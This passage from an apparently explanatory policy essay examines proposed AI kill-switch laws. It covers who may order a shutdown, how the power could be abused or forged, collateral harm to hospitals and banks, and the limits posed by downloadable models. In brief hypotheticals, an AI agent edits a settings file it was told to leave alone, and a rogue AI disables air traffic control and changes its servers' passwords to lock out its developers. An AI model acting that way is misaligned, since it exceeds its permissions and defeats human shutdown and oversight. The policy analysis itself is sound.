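Klaassen and Frazier object that nobody has clearly settled who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill settles the first two questions reasonably well. The homeland security secretary would decide, and the order would go to a particular company about a particular system. The bill is much weaker on the third question, since almost any misbehavior could count as a loss of control.

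The February dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic suggests how an official could exploit this. Suppose a company refuses a government contract, and the next week one of its AI agents edits a settings file it was supposed to leave alone. The secretary could declare a covered incident and threaten to suspend the model. A court would probably find a full shutdown disproportionate, but customers might begin to leave before it ruled.

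Supporters can point to strong public concern. The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. But people who want companies to be able to shut down every powerful model may not trust a particular secretary to order a shutdown.

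This objection is very strong against the present text but weaker against shutdown powers in general. Congress could limit the loss-of-control test to conduct that has caused serious harm or is likely to, and could require the government's AI testing center to confirm the facts in writing. Confirmation would take time, so the law might let the secretary act alone for the first 48 hours.

### A switch that attackers could use

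The CyberScoop commentary *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that mandatory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure. It compares them to the Clipper Chip, which the Clinton administration promoted in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting the government obtain the keys. A researcher soon showed that users could get around the government's access. Few people wanted the chip, and the administration gave up on it.

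The comparison is only partly fair. With the Clipper chip, the government would have held the means to unlock people's calls. Under Lieu's bill, the developer would keep control of the switch, and the government would order the developer to use it. Companies that run models on their own servers can already turn them off, so that weakness already exists in their systems.

Still, a hospital that depends on a model is vulnerable to anyone who can shut it down, including a disloyal employee. A hostile government might also forge an order, or cause a small incident in the hope that officials would overreact. Sobel's amendment carries more of this risk because it would give ministers a dedicated line to every covered data center, and could let a person they designate turn systems off directly. Companies could require two employees to approve a shutdown, and could call the agency back on a known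 number before obeying an order. An exercise would show whether companies follow these steps.

Others doubt the switch would work at all. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario in which a rogue AI has disabled air traffic control and locked its developers out by changing the passwords on its own servers. The developers' own controls would then be useless, and somebody would have to disconnect the network or the power.

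*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper from a Georgetown University research center, describes how to interrupt an AI system at different levels, from a single chip or user account to a whole data center. The person who controls the right switch may not work for the developer. Orders under Lieu's bill go to the developer or another large company that offers the model, so the bill might not cover the data center's owner. Sobel's amendment would cover the data center but can't compel a foreign developer to cooperate. A government would probably need both kinds of authority, along with a current list of whom to call.

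### Services that depend on the model

Shutting down an AI model can itself cause an emergency if hospitals, banks or power companies rely on it. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend looking for the least disruptive step that would stop the incident, and warn that broader steps may do more collateral damage. How much disruption is acceptable depends on how much harm the AI is causing.

Suppose a full shutdown would stop 95 percent of the harm but cost users $30 million a day, while blocking one pattern of use would stop 70 percent and cost them $1 million. If the system is causing $40 million of harm a day, the full shutdown gains 38 − 30, or $8 million a day, and the narrow block gains 28 − 1, or $27 million. The narrow block is clearly better. If the harm is $400 million a day, the shutdown gains $350 million and the block $279 million, so the shutdown is better. The two are equal when the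 daily harm, *H*, satisfies

0.95*H* − 30 = 0.70*H* − 1

which gives *H* = $116 million.

Lieu's bill requires the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rule on shutdown capability. When the secretary issues an order, however, the order must be proportionate to the incident, and the bill does not mention the people who would lose the service. One added sentence could require the secretary to weigh the effect on them as well. The law could also require developers to file their own version of a living will, with plans for moving essential customers to an older model.

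Companies have begun adding provisions like kill switches to their contracts with AI vendors, according to TechTarget. These provisions help a business stop a faulty tool in its own offices, but the business also needs a fallback in case someone else turns the tool off.

### Models that anyone can download

Lieu accepts that no order to a developer can recall a model whose weights are already public. As written, the bill would not affect such models, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). He called them "a difficult problem" because people can change a model however they like once they have downloaded it.

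This limit could grow more important, since Chinese developers release strong models openly. If a shutdown power makes American models seem less dependable, customers could move to models that no government can switch off, and the power would then protect against a smaller share of the danger.

The power could still be useful. The best downloadable models are still some months behind the best closed ones, so a new ability will often appear first in a system that its developer can stop. Large attacks also need a lot of computing power, much of it rented. Sobel's amendment could cover a downloadable model in a British data center because it applies according to where a system runs, regardless of who made it. It would not cover a copy on somebody's own computers or in another country. For those copies, governments would have to rely on testing models before release and strengthening the systems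 that attackers might target.

### Crowding out everyday rules

Some people who favor regulating AI may worry that Congress will pass an emergency law and then consider the problem solved. A kill switch is easy to explain and cheaper for companies than regular tests and audits, so legislators who want credit for acting have good reason to prefer it.

Lieu's bill would leave state rules alone, except that it would exempt companies' submissions from state public-records laws. The FRONTIER Act would restrict states more, because as introduced it would block new state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a version that would keep more protective state laws, but the text of that version had not appeared by late November, Broadband Breakfast reports. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that prevents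 states from going beyond federal standards, and he is drafting another bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

At least one leading supporter of the kill switch also wants everyday rules. But he hopes to pass the switch first, in a short session after an election, and Congress may then lose interest in the rest. No legislature has yet passed a law like this for AI, so there is no direct evidence either way.

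An emergency power would also work badly without everyday rules. Under Lieu's bill, officials would often learn of an incident only from the company's report. Rasser's 72-hour review depends on tests the agency has already run. If Congress passed the shutdown power alone, the secretary might have to decide whether to shut down a model that no government employee had examined.
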